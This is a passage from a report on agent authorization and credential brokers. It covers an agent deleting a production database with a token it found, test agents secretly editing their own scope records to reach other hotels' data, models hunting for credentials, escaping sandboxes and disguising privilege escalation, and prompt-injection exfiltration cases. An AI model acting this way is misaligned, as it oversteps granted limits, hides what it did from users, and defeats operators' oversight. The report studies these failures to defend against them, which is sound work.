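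Crane had claimed that customers couldn't restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited authority. Abdelwahab's list contradicts this for environments and for resources such as projects. But he concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than it needed.

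Crane's complaint seems to hold for operations. The account, workspace and project tokens differ in how many of a customer's resources they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions no token that can only manage domains. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion but could not have managed the domains of production services. A project token for production presumably could have, but if Railway's API let that token perform any operation within its scope, the agent could also have used it to delete the production volume. Allowing domain management while blocking deletion in the same environment requires a limit on the kind of operation.

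As with the shop's payment key, the reason a credential was created doesn't show what the receiving service will let it do. Anyone who stores a credential where an agent can find it needs to know everything it allows. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete production volumes.

### Where the accounts of the recovery differ

The two companies' statements give different impressions of what the deletion destroyed.

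| | Crane, more than 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Backups of the volume | Deleted with it, because Railway stored them in the same volume | Only appeared to be unavailable in the dashboard |
| PocketOS's data | Restored from a backup three months old, with large gaps | Fully restored |
| Railway's ability to recover it | Railway could not yet give an answer | Railway had recovered the database |

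Timing accounts for the differences in the second and third rows. Tom's Hardware reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane relayed a message from Railway's chief executive that the company had recovered the data. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* also reports that he later confirmed the recovery.

The disagreement about backups is harder to settle. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab distinguishes the backups a customer schedules from "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site for every customer. He writes that the agent's request triggered a cascading deletion, which also applies to dependent records, and that this made the backups look unavailable. He does not say whether Railway recovered the data from the scheduled backups, which would mean they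 survived, or from the offsite copy.

Either way, PocketOS had no usable recent copy when it needed one. On the Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental vehicles, and PocketOS's customers had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The data was restored only after this disruption.

### Why the dashboard's safeguards did not apply

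Railway's dashboard requires confirmation to delete a volume and then gives the customer 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo.

A confirmation box is part of a web page. When a person clicks "delete", the page shows the box and waits for an answer before it sends the deletion request to the server. A program that sends the request directly never loads the page, so the box never appears. The same applies to hidden menus, disabled buttons and on-screen warnings. They can prevent a person's mistake, but an API caller is bound only by what the server enforces.

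Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Requiring the typed name would do little in an API, because the agent could supply it. An approval sent to a person's phone would be stronger if the agent can't read the phone's messages. But requiring that approval would also interrupt scripts that routinely delete storage with no one waiting to respond.

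Railway extended the delay instead. According to Abdelwahab, all deletions, including those requested through the API, can now be reversed for 48 hours, and Railway delays the deletion of backups as well. The server applies this rule, so it covers requests from a shell as well as clicks in the dashboard. Scripts can still use the API to request deletions without waiting for approval.

The change limits the damage from a mistaken deletion if somebody notices within 48 hours, but it does not reduce the token's authority. An agent with a similar token could still perform other operations, and a waiting period cannot undo the copying of confidential data. Abdelwahab promises only that Railway will reconsider how it presents the different levels of token access.

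Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and selects which projects the agent may manage, and the server issues short-lived tokens that don't have to be stored on disk. The agent gets a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. If the agent also has a shell and an old account token remains in a project folder, it can use that token as PocketOS's agent did. The MCP server reduces the need for stored tokens, but someone still has to find and revoke the old ones.

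### Over-broad authorization or a bypass?

One could reasonably object that the PocketOS agent didn't bypass anything. Railway's API authenticated the token, which had authority over the whole account, and then performed the requested operation. Abdelwahab notes that the API treated the request as it would one from an automated script. On this view, the API's authorization was too broad, and calling the incident a bypass diverts attention from the token.

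The objection is correct about Railway's API check, because the API did check the request and the request passed. Even an API that checked every request would have deleted the same volume if given the same token, so the direct remedy is to issue tokens with fewer permissions.

The request bypassed the dashboard's confirmation and delay. Abdelwahab writes that the agent skipped safeguards Railway had already built. The request also bypassed a limit set by PocketOS, which had assigned the agent to staging, because Railway's API didn't enforce that boundary. Strictly speaking, neither was an API check, since the confirmation and delay were part of the dashboard and the assignment to staging was an instruction to the agent.

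Under either description, the deletion falls in the gap. The agent could reach Railway's API, the API accepted the token for the deletion, and PocketOS had not permitted the deletion. But the two descriptions lead to different repairs, and neither repair alone fully closes the gap. If PocketOS had only replaced the account token with a narrower one, the agent could still have reached Railway from its shell with any other token it found. If PocketOS had only blocked the shell's traffic to Railway, the account token would have remained in its file, and any program that could read the file and reach Railway by another route could have used it.

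## What agents do when a check refuses them

A developer might argue that bypass paths matter little if the model behaves well. When the refund API refuses a $950 refund, such a model would tell the customer that a supervisor has to approve it, and would not use the database login in its shell. On this view, the gap overstates the danger because it counts every effect that an agent could cause.

Experiments from 2026 support part of this reply. Some models stopped when a check refused them or switched to an approved alternative. Others got around the check, and behavior varied between releases from the same company.

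### An experiment with hotel records

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a property-management system in which many hotels share one database. Each hotel is a tenant, a customer whose records other customers must not see. They call a language model a stochastic deputy. Like Hardy's compiler, it holds more authority than any single request needs, but it may use that authority differently each time it receives the same input.

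In every trial, the agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels and was currently working in one of them. The agent had no database login, so it had to request reservations from a tool server that did. Most of the agents also had a shell. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- The agent could name the hotel whose reservations it wanted. The server confirmed that the user had access to that hotel before answering.
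- The tool had no field for a hotel. The server took the hotel from a record of the current session.
- The agent could name the hotel, but its instructions told it never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asked.

In some trials, the user made a plausible request for the same figures for a second hotel, to prepare a comparison. Others contained an injected instruction, either written to look like a privileged system directive or hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. A few were controls with only an ordinary task. A trial counted as a leak if the tool returned any row from a hotel other than the current one. The researchers determined this from the server's log and ignored the agent's own account.

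They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. The table gives the leaks that followed the plausible request.

| Model | Agent names the hotel | Session sets the hotel | Agent names the hotel, instructions forbid others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | No trials |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | No trials |
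| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | No trials |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All models | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

When the agent could name the hotel, the server answered all 26 agents that asked for the second hotel. Its check worked as designed, because the user did have access to that hotel. The other 15 agents, all GPT-5.6 models, never asked for it. Several agents said the request might not be authorized but supplied the data anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance but included the figures in the same answer.

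These 26 cases are leaks only if a policy confines the agent to the current hotel. Without such a policy, a user who is allowed to see both hotels has received a comparison. Baig and colleagues chose the request because nothing in its wording shows whether it is legitimate. As with Railway's account token, the server accepted more than the task required, and the agents didn't need a bypass path.

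The written prohibition seems to have worked, with no leaks in 33 trials. The evidence that it changed anything comes only from Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without the prohibition and in none of 18 with it. The GPT-5.6 models did not leak in either case. Nobody tested the prohibition on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the two models that got around the tool that had no hotel field.

### Twelve agents that widened their own access

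The tool without a hotel field never accepted a request that named another hotel. But in 12 of the 56 trials, the agent got the second hotel's data by editing a writable record of its own scope, which made the server answer as if the user were working in that hotel. None of the 12 agents disclosed this to the user, and the researchers' first detector missed most of these cases.

The agents didn't need the database login they lacked, because they could change what the server would accept from them. Baig and colleagues attribute the result to their test setup, because their production design signs the scope cryptographically and an agent cannot forge the signature. They also conclude that removing a field from a tool achieves little if the agent can rewrite the information that replaces it.

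No attacker was involved in these trials. The user had asked for the figures, and the agents altered the record to supply them. At least 24 of the 56 agents visibly tried to read the other hotel's data: all 13 Gemini agents, 8 of the 13 GPT-5.4 mini agents and 3 of the 13 Claude agents. More may have been willing to try, but agents in trials that used MCP had no way to express such a request. Several Claude agents considered altering the record but decided against it. One wrote that altering it would be "circumventing the control rather than working within it."

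With 13 trials per model, only large differences are meaningful. The 95 percent Wilson interval, the researchers' measure of uncertainty, is 58 to 96 percent for Gemini (11 alterations), 1 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4 mini (one) and 0 to 23 percent for Claude (none). Gemini therefore made alterations clearly more often than the other two under these conditions, but there is too little data to distinguish GPT-5.4 mini from Claude. The two trials with the small Qwen and Llama models provide almost no evidence about either.

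### Whether the shell made the difference

All 12 agents that altered their records had a shell. The Qwen and Llama agents had no shell, and none of them leaked through a tool without a hotel field. The agents without a shell also ran the smallest models, and those models came from different companies. Either fact could explain the difference, which Baig and colleagues first attributed to the shell.

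The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with one model, Claude Opus 5. They kept the prompts, tools, connection and scope the same and changed only whether the agent also had a shell and file access. With the tool that had no hotel field, the agent leaked in none of the 15 trials with the shell and none of the 15 without it.

This result led them to withdraw their first conclusion. They now argue that the capability to write to a record is necessary for an agent to alter it, but not sufficient. Whether an agent uses that capability depends on how its model tends to behave, which varies between vendors and releases. They still advise defenders to restrict the capability, because a model update can change that behavior without the defender doing anything.

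The comparison is weaker than its 30 clean trials might suggest. Claude received the plausible request with this tool only 13 times in the whole experiment, so at least 17 of the 30 trials contained something else. Most or all of those must have contained injected instructions, which Claude ignored even when the tool would have let it comply. The comparison also used MCP, while all 12 alterations happened when the agent reached the tool server through a command line. It does show that a shell doesn't make every model alter its scope, but not what Gemini would have done in the same comparison.

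Responses to injected instructions are further evidence that disposition varies between models. When the agent could name the hotel, GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the fake system directive in all 18 trials, and the GPT-5.6 models ignored it in all 15. GPT-5.4 mini and the GPT-5.6 models also differ in size and in how they connected to the server, so the newer release may not be the only reason for the difference. Gemini obeyed the directive in all 18 trials and the hidden guest note in 9 of 18. GPT-5.4 mini ignored the guest note every time, so resistance to one kind of injection did not predict resistance to the other.

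The same injected instructions caused no leaks in 108 trials of the other two arrangements. All of these trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had also ignored the instructions in the first arrangement, so the result is only weak evidence about models that follow such instructions.

Baig and colleagues point out that a run of clean trials in such tests limits how high the failure rate can be but never shows that failure is impossible. If an agent gets around a refusal with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below one in a thousand, a team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. Fifteen clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 20 percent.

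Even a low bypass rate matters when refusals are frequent. If the shop's API refuses its agent 200 times a month and the agent bypasses 1 percent of those refusals, the shop should expect two bypasses a month, with an 87 percent chance of at least one. The risk is higher if an attacker can reword a request until it works, because the trials are no longer a random sample of what the agent will face.

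### Agents that never consult the check

An agent can also avoid a refusal by using tools that bypass the check. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorization gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and decides whether to allow each tool call it receives. Kodathala tested it with two agent runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls, and left their built-in shell, file and web tools enabled. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request.

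Kodathala doesn't report the number of runs, the prompts or the names of the models, so this observation shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. It also doesn't show how well the model follows rules. If two tools can do the same job, a model may choose either one unless its instructions specify which to use, and Kodathala doesn't report the instructions.

Kodathala's paper has more data on whether models refuse attacks in the first place. Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, five times each, and counted a scenario as refused only if the model made no dangerous tool call in any run. Among the 14 models that completed all the scenarios, Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the set, refused four.

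A model's response can also change as its input grows. In another of Kodathala's tests, an instruction to send data to an outsider was buried in a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction when the log was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but tried to follow it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. GPT-5 mini refused at every length. A team that tests its agent only with short prompts could miss such a change.

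### Agents with an approved alternative

Agents behaved much better when they had a permitted way to continue. Santos-Grueiro, whose commit-time authorization requires a valid approval at the moment of the write, tested this on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The agents had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and publish the result. A release service kept separate approvals for production and staging. In one condition, the owner withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

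GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each faced this four times. The service refused to publish to production in all 12 cases. In 11, the agent published to staging instead, under the separate approval, and in the other it stopped.

The task instructions told the OpenHands agents to use staging if they lost production approval, so their choice shows that they could follow a rule they already had. They also had less opportunity to do otherwise, because the protected repository was outside their sandbox. The hotel agents, by contrast, had no approved way to get the second hotel's data and could alter the record that blocked their access. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and the OpenHands results cannot show whether the same agents would have used a bypass path if one had been open. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 4 31B, rarely got as far as publishing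 anything, so their results are weak evidence of how they handle a refusal.

Santos-Grueiro also ran the tasks with a service that did not check the approval. The same three models then published to production in all 12 cases after the owner had withdrawn permission. They had read a valid approval earlier and didn't check again. A model can break the rule without any deliberate attempt to bypass it if permission is withdrawn after the model checks.

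A larger set of 18 tasks supports this explanation. The agents' instructions allowed a write only while the approval and its conditions still held, but the service did not enforce this. When the approval or its conditions changed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the write without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the agents received a notice, those figures fell to one and zero. Most of Qwen's remaining violations happened because it had sent the write before a notice could arrive.

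A refusal can prompt an agent to check the current state before it tries again. In tests with LangChain, another framework for building agents, the service refused outdated requests in 20 runs across four models, and the agent reread the state each time before retrying. Those runs produced 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones, although every write still had to pass the check.

Caution can also stop legitimate work. In a more restricted test, where a model could only commit or abort, GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 actions that the system had flagged as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. It treated them as needing another check, which the test did not allow. An agent that behaved this way at the shop would avoid many violations but leave many legitimate refunds undone.

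### Credentials that models found for themselves

In the PocketOS deletion, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used a token it had found. Anthropic had already reported increases in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in that model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, but said they did not affect its assessment of whether to deploy the model. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, Anthropic also warned in the card that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission.

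In a separate test by the security company Aikido, Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in an API in 9 of 10 runs, TechRepublic reports. Aikido used one version of OpenClaw and one artificial application, with the model's extended reasoning turned off, and its researchers expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. Because the flaw was in the API, the test concerns a faulty check more than a path around a working one.

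More direct evidence comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic decided not to make generally available. An online guide titled *Claude Code* summarizes the incidents that involved the coding agent of that name. Earlier versions of the model searched information about running processes for credentials and used such access to get past their sandbox, sometimes after Claude Code had explicitly warned them not to. In another case, Claude Code blocked a process that an earlier version had tried to run with elevated permissions. The model disguised the elevation and tried again, but Claude Code caught that attempt too.

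Models have also used credentials they found on real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. SecurityWeek describes an exercise in which Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation prevented it. It then reached the internet and accessed a third party's system, which it took to be part of the exercise. There it found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access and collected more credentials. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI says its agents also used credentials that third parties had left publicly exposed.

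The models in these evaluations were told to break into something, so the results are weak evidence of how often a customer support agent would use a password it came across. They do show that models can react differently to the same kind of warning sign. IT Brief New Zealand reports on three Claude models that reached real systems in such exercises. Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected this but decided it was still in a simulation. An internal research model, which had used exposed credentials to compromise a company's application, stopped once it concluded the target was unrelated to the exercise.

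Anthropic later edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests an improvement between releases, but the flags cover misaligned behavior broadly and don't isolate the use of found credentials. The comparison also doesn't state the underlying rates, so Astra's could still be too high for a particular deployment. Astra's system card also discusses how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being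 tested, limits what such results reveal about its behavior elsewhere.

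## Taking credentials out of the agent's reach

If nobody can predict whether a model will use a password it finds, the safest course is to leave no passwords where it can find them. At the shop, this is easy for the payment provider's key, which the agent doesn't need for refunds. The shop can delete the key from the shell's configuration file, have the provider issue a new one for the programs that need it, and revoke the old one.

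Often, though, an agent needs some of the access a credential grants. To investigate a failed order, the shop's agent may need to check whether the payment provider charged the customer's card, and the provider requires a key for that request. A credential broker, a program outside the agent's control, stores credentials and adds them to the requests it approves, so the agent can check the charge without having the key.

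### A payment lookup through a broker

Suppose the agent wants the payment record for order 5120. The lookup takes six steps:

1. The agent writes a web request to the payment provider and puts a placeholder, such as the name PAYMENT_KEY, where the key belongs. The placeholder has no value to anyone who steals it.
2. The broker receives the request and identifies the caller, for example by a token that is valid only for this agent session.
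3. It looks up the destination that the shop has approved for this secret and confirms that the request is going there.
4. It checks the operation. The shop's rule lets the agent read payment records but not create refunds of any amount, because refunds have to go through the refund API.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the provider.
6. It removes any copy of the key from the provider's reply, logs the request and passes the rest of the reply to the agent.

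If the agent asks the provider for a $950 refund, the broker refuses at the fourth step. The agent can still go through the database, because a broker protects only the credentials someone has moved into it.

Existing brokers implement these steps in different ways. According to *Credentials*, part of Docker's sandbox documentation, an environment variable can contain a dummy value such as "proxy-managed" so that software expecting a key doesn't stop with an error. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted agent service, in which a proxy receives a token associated with the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. Maiti's design for the healthcare company puts the keys in a second container beside each agent's own. The program in that container also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests.

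Many brokers apply only a coarse rule for the fourth step. The security blogger joe-b-security (2026) describes one whose store lists a value and a domain for each secret. OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for a tool that gives models a command line, describes the same arrangement for containers that OpenAI hosts. At the shop, a rule based only on the domain would let the agent create refunds as well as read records, because both requests go to the same provider. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a stricter broker that accepts only web requests matching a predefined schema, so the agent has permission for one kind of action instead of general use of a key. They have built a prototype and planned how to evaluate it.

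In the earlier condition, a broker replaces the payment key in *K* with the session token. The broker also becomes a far end, and it accepts any request its rules allow. If those rules allow refunds of any size, the $950 refund stays in the gap even though the agent never sees the key.

The broker also needs protection from the agent's shell. As the tests on environment variables showed, one process can often read the secrets of another that runs under the same user account. The broker that joe-b-security describes won't load its secrets file if every user on the machine can read it, but that check doesn't keep out a process running as the file's owner. Running the broker under a separate user account, or in a separate container or machine, gives better protection.

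### Weaker credentials for the agent

Some designs let the agent hold a credential. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares three models. In the first, a proxy inserts the credential, as in the payment lookup. In the second, the broker uses a long-lived credential to obtain a narrow, short-lived token, which the agent presents directly to the service. In the third, the broker gives the agent the long-lived credential itself and schedules its revocation. Hartman advises against the third model except for old services that offer nothing better, because the credential stays valid indefinitely if the revocation fails.

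Hartman recommends the second model as the default. A proxy adds a network hop to every call, can become a bottleneck, and has to handle each service's request format. Agentgateway's developers (2026), who make such a proxy, prefer the first model, arguing that a short-lived token is still a reusable secret in the agent's hands. For the shop's payment key, the first model seems better, because lookups are rare and a refund is hard to reverse. A data-processing agent that makes thousands of calls a minute might need the second. Hartman's text is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, and has no formal standing there.

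If the agent must hold a credential, the simplest way for the shop to limit the damage is to use separate identities for reading and writing. If the payment provider offers a read-only key, the agent can look up charges with it but cannot create a refund, whatever path its requests take. The shop's payout job keeps the key that can write. But a read-only key doesn't protect confidential records, and some providers don't offer one.

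A token can also name its audience, meaning the service that should accept it, and its scope, meaning the operations it permits. In the attack on Railway, an internal scheduling system accepted a credential intended only for completing builds. A service can reject tokens meant for other services, but only if it checks each token's audience. Anthropic considers narrow scope insufficient by itself, because it assumes limits on what a model can do with a restricted token, and models keep getting better. The same concern applies to the operations that a broker permits.

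**Token exchange** (IETF RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can have a different audience and a narrower scope, and can record both the user and the program acting for that user. When the shop's agent handles customer 8812's question, it could exchange proof of that customer's session for a token that lets it read only that customer's orders. The request would then carry its own authority, as the remedy for a confused deputy requires. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), the standard only partly ensures that each exchange narrows authority, and it doesn't provide revocation or protection against a stolen token. A July 2026 draft by Sweeney combines existing mechanisms to add cascading revocation, in which cancelling one token also cancels those derived from it.

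Binding a token to its holder prevents a thief who copies only the token from using it. Under RFC 8705, a token works only over a connection that the client opens with a particular certificate. Under RFC 9449, the client signs a proof for each request with a private key, and the service checks it against the key named in the token. But the agent's shell may be able to use the certificate or private key, so binding does little to stop the agent from misusing its token.

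Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker that combines these measures. In their tests, it resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, the credential that identifies the running program. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take any of them with an ordinary shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The 1.5 figure reflects how small the simulated tasks were, and the simulations did not use a language model. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the code.

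**Per-task logins** apply the same idea to the database. When a support task begins, a broker creates a database role with a random password, grants it only the permissions the task needs, and gives the login to the agent. For a failed order, the role might have only read access to the orders and payments tables. When the task ends, the broker closes the role's connections, withdraws its permissions and deletes it. If the database logs queries, each query appears under a role that belongs to a single task, and the broker's records can show who started that task.

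This cleanup is necessary even if the password has an expiry date, because PostgreSQL checks the date only when a client logs in. A connection opened a minute before the password expires can stay open for hours. The broker's own login must be able to create roles and grant permissions, which makes it more powerful than the logins it gives out. During the task, the agent can read every row its role can read, including other customers' orders, unless the database restricts the role further.

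### What a shorter lifetime changes

Cutting a token's lifetime from 90 days to 15 minutes shrinks the period in which a stolen copy works by a factor of 90 × 24 × 60 / 15 = 8,640. The benefit depends on how soon the thief uses the copy. If a token with lifetime *L* leaks at a random moment while it is valid, it still works after a delay *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*L*, provided *d* is shorter than *L*. After a longer delay, it has always expired.

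| Delay before use | 90-day token still works | 15-minute token still works |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | More than 99.99% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 99.99% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 99.95% | Never |
| 1 week | 92% | Never |

Shortening a token's lifetime from 90 days to 15 minutes protects very well against someone who finds the token in last week's log, but it does almost nothing against misuse within seconds. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds by the founder's account, which is a hundredth of the shorter lifetime. The change also does little to restrict an agent that can renew its token, because the agent can keep its access for the same 90 days by renewing repeatedly.

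Suresh and Gao (2026) go much further in *AgentCap*. In their example policy for a banking agent, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. They note that expiry and rate limits can't distinguish a legitimate call from one prompted by an attacker, and a single call is enough to send money to the wrong person. AgentCap therefore also ties each token to an action and a resource, and checks where the recipient's name came from. If the name appears only in untrusted text, such as a message the agent has read, AgentCap refuses the payment.

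In single runs of two prompt-injection benchmarks, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 with AgentCap in place. Those runs tested all of AgentCap's checks together, so they don't show how much the short lifetime contributed.

### Where brokers fail

A broker can send a request to the right destination and still allow harm there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a failure in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on a user's computer. Cowork's network filter allowed requests to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain both hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Following the instructions, Claude read other files and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved destination.

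The attacker supplied the credential used for the upload, so the user's credentials played no part. Taking secrets away from an agent therefore doesn't determine what *K* contains, since anyone whose text reaches the agent can add to it. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to that copy of Cowork. The company now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function the domain offers.

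A reply can also return the secret to the agent. Some websites help developers test by sending back the headers they receive, including any credential. OpenAI's documentation uses such a site as the approved destination in its example of a protected secret, which is a dummy value, and the prompt asks the model to report what it sees. OpenAI states that real values don't appear in text visible to the model, but the documentation describes only how the proxy inserts them into outgoing requests. Unless the value is removed from replies, an approved site of this kind would reveal it.

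Redirects create a similar risk. A server can answer a request with an instruction to repeat it at another address. If the broker follows that instruction with the key still attached, it sends the key to a destination nobody approved. joe-b-security's broker connects only to the domain listed for the secret. Another safe choice is to return the redirect to the agent, whose next request must pass all the checks again.

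AgentSH, a product from the vendor Canyon Road, scrubs replies, removing sensitive values before the agent sees them. Scrubbing that searches for the exact key would miss an encoded copy. It would also miss a different credential, such as a new key that the broker has never stored. A reply would contain such a key if the payment provider lets the key's holder create more keys and the broker permits that operation, so the shop has to forbid such operations in the fourth step.

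Old copies of a credential can let an agent bypass even a correctly configured broker. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines third-party packages that extend agents with instructions and code. Of the leaked credentials it found, 89.6 percent were immediately exploitable. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities, because agent frameworks add a program's printed output to the text that the model reads. Removing a secret from the original package often didn't help, because other developers' copies still contained it. A team that moves a key into a broker should therefore put a new key there and revoke the old one.

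A broker may be installed but not turned on. In OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in Maiti's audit, the proxy that replaces secrets with stand-in values is off by default. OpenClaw also lets administrators store values as ordinary environment variables. Commands it runs for the agent receive these values as plain text, so the agent can print or send them.

Finally, an attacker may compromise the broker, which holds many credentials in one place. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that stores companies' keys for many AI providers. Attackers put credential-stealing code into published LiteLLM packages, and the wider campaign affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. That estimate covers more than the keys LiteLLM stored, because the attackers also stole database passwords and cloud keys from machines running the packages.

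Hartman's design separates the component that approves requests from the one that handles credentials, so an attacker would have to take over both to approve a request and obtain its credential. The component that handles credentials still has to keep each one in memory briefly to use it. The shop can limit the damage by giving the broker a read-only payment key, so that an attacker who took over the broker could read payment records but not issue refunds.

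### The 2026 vault evaluation

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the Corvic Security Vault, a broker in production use. Code running in Corvic's sandbox receives the names of connectors, each tied to one outside service, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that service. The researchers were testing their own employer's product.

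Two experiments on 27 September 2026 each used a single connector, one for FRED, an economic data service, and the other for GitHub, which hosts software code. The expected result for each of 16 probes was recorded beforehand.

- They searched the sandbox for credentials and found none in its 20 environment variables, the process environment file or 12 common file locations.
- A request to GitHub succeeded as an authenticated user, although the code had supplied no credential.
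- Three websites that send back the headers they receive, none of them an approved destination, returned no credential.
- OpenAI's API, for which the sandbox had no connector, reported missing authentication in both experiments.
- The cloud metadata services of Amazon and Google did not respond within six seconds.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. A request to FRED failed because the connector put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the URL. The researchers scored this failure separately because it was a functional problem and leaked nothing.

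This failure weakens the first experiment somewhat. The absence of a key at an unapproved website is informative only if the vault inserts the key at the approved one. The successful GitHub request confirmed that it did in the second experiment, but nothing confirmed it in the first. The evidence that the vault withholds credentials from other destinations therefore comes mainly from the second experiment's requests to one unrelated API and two websites that return the headers they receive.

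The probes covered naming a secret, checking the destination and inserting the credential. They did not test whether the vault refuses a harmful operation at an approved destination, how it handles redirects, or what happens when an approved destination returns the header. The probes were hand-picked, so 16 successes out of 16 can't be used to estimate how often the vault fails.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. With a vault, the score for finding a credential in the sandbox fell from 20 to 4. The two highest remaining scores were for a connector with too many permissions, which fell only from 20 to 15, and prompt injection, which fell from 25 to 12. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the small drop for the connector is easy to justify, because storing a token in a vault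 doesn't change what the token permits.

### Is a broker the strongest repair?

Kodathala's test agents used their built-in tools and never consulted the aiAuthZ gateway. Kodathala proposes three fixes, ranked from weakest to strongest. The first is a program that scans configuration files and reports an error if an agent has both the gateway and overlapping built-in tools. The second is a locked-down network in which the agent's only outbound route is to the gateway and the agent cannot access the host's files. Kodathala ranks a credential broker highest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secret to use.

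No experiment in the paper compares the three. Kodathala confirmed that the configuration scanner accepts a safe setup and rejects an unsafe one, and the other experiments mostly test the gateway's decisions. By default, the gateway only approves or refuses calls. The agent's runtime carries out the approved ones, so it would presumably need its own credential. To use the broker, an operator has to turn on an optional component that forwards the calls.

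The ranking can still be checked against particular paths.

| Path | Locked-down network | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|
| The shell sends a refund request to the payment provider with a key from a file | Blocks the request | Leaves no key in the file, if the shop has removed and revoked the old one |
| The shell uses an internal email service that requires no credential | Blocks the request | Has no effect |
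| The agent reveals the payment key in a reply to a customer | Doesn't prevent it, and the customer can use the key from elsewhere | Leaves the agent no key to reveal |
| The agent requests a harmful operation that the gateway permits | Has no effect | Has no effect |

The second row is a counterexample to the ranking. The third supports Kodathala, because a key can work from any machine that reaches the provider, while a network rule covers only the agent's own environment. Neither row supports the stronger claim in Bhinder (2026), *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, that sandboxing and network controls don't matter once an agent can read an API key. They do matter in the first row, where the agent has the key but can't reach the provider.

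In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine setup steps, to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the upload and keeping the file out of Claude's reach. Either measure alone would have stopped this theft. Hartman also treats the two measures as complementary and recommends blocking direct traffic from agents to the services behind a broker, in case an agent obtains a credential some other way.

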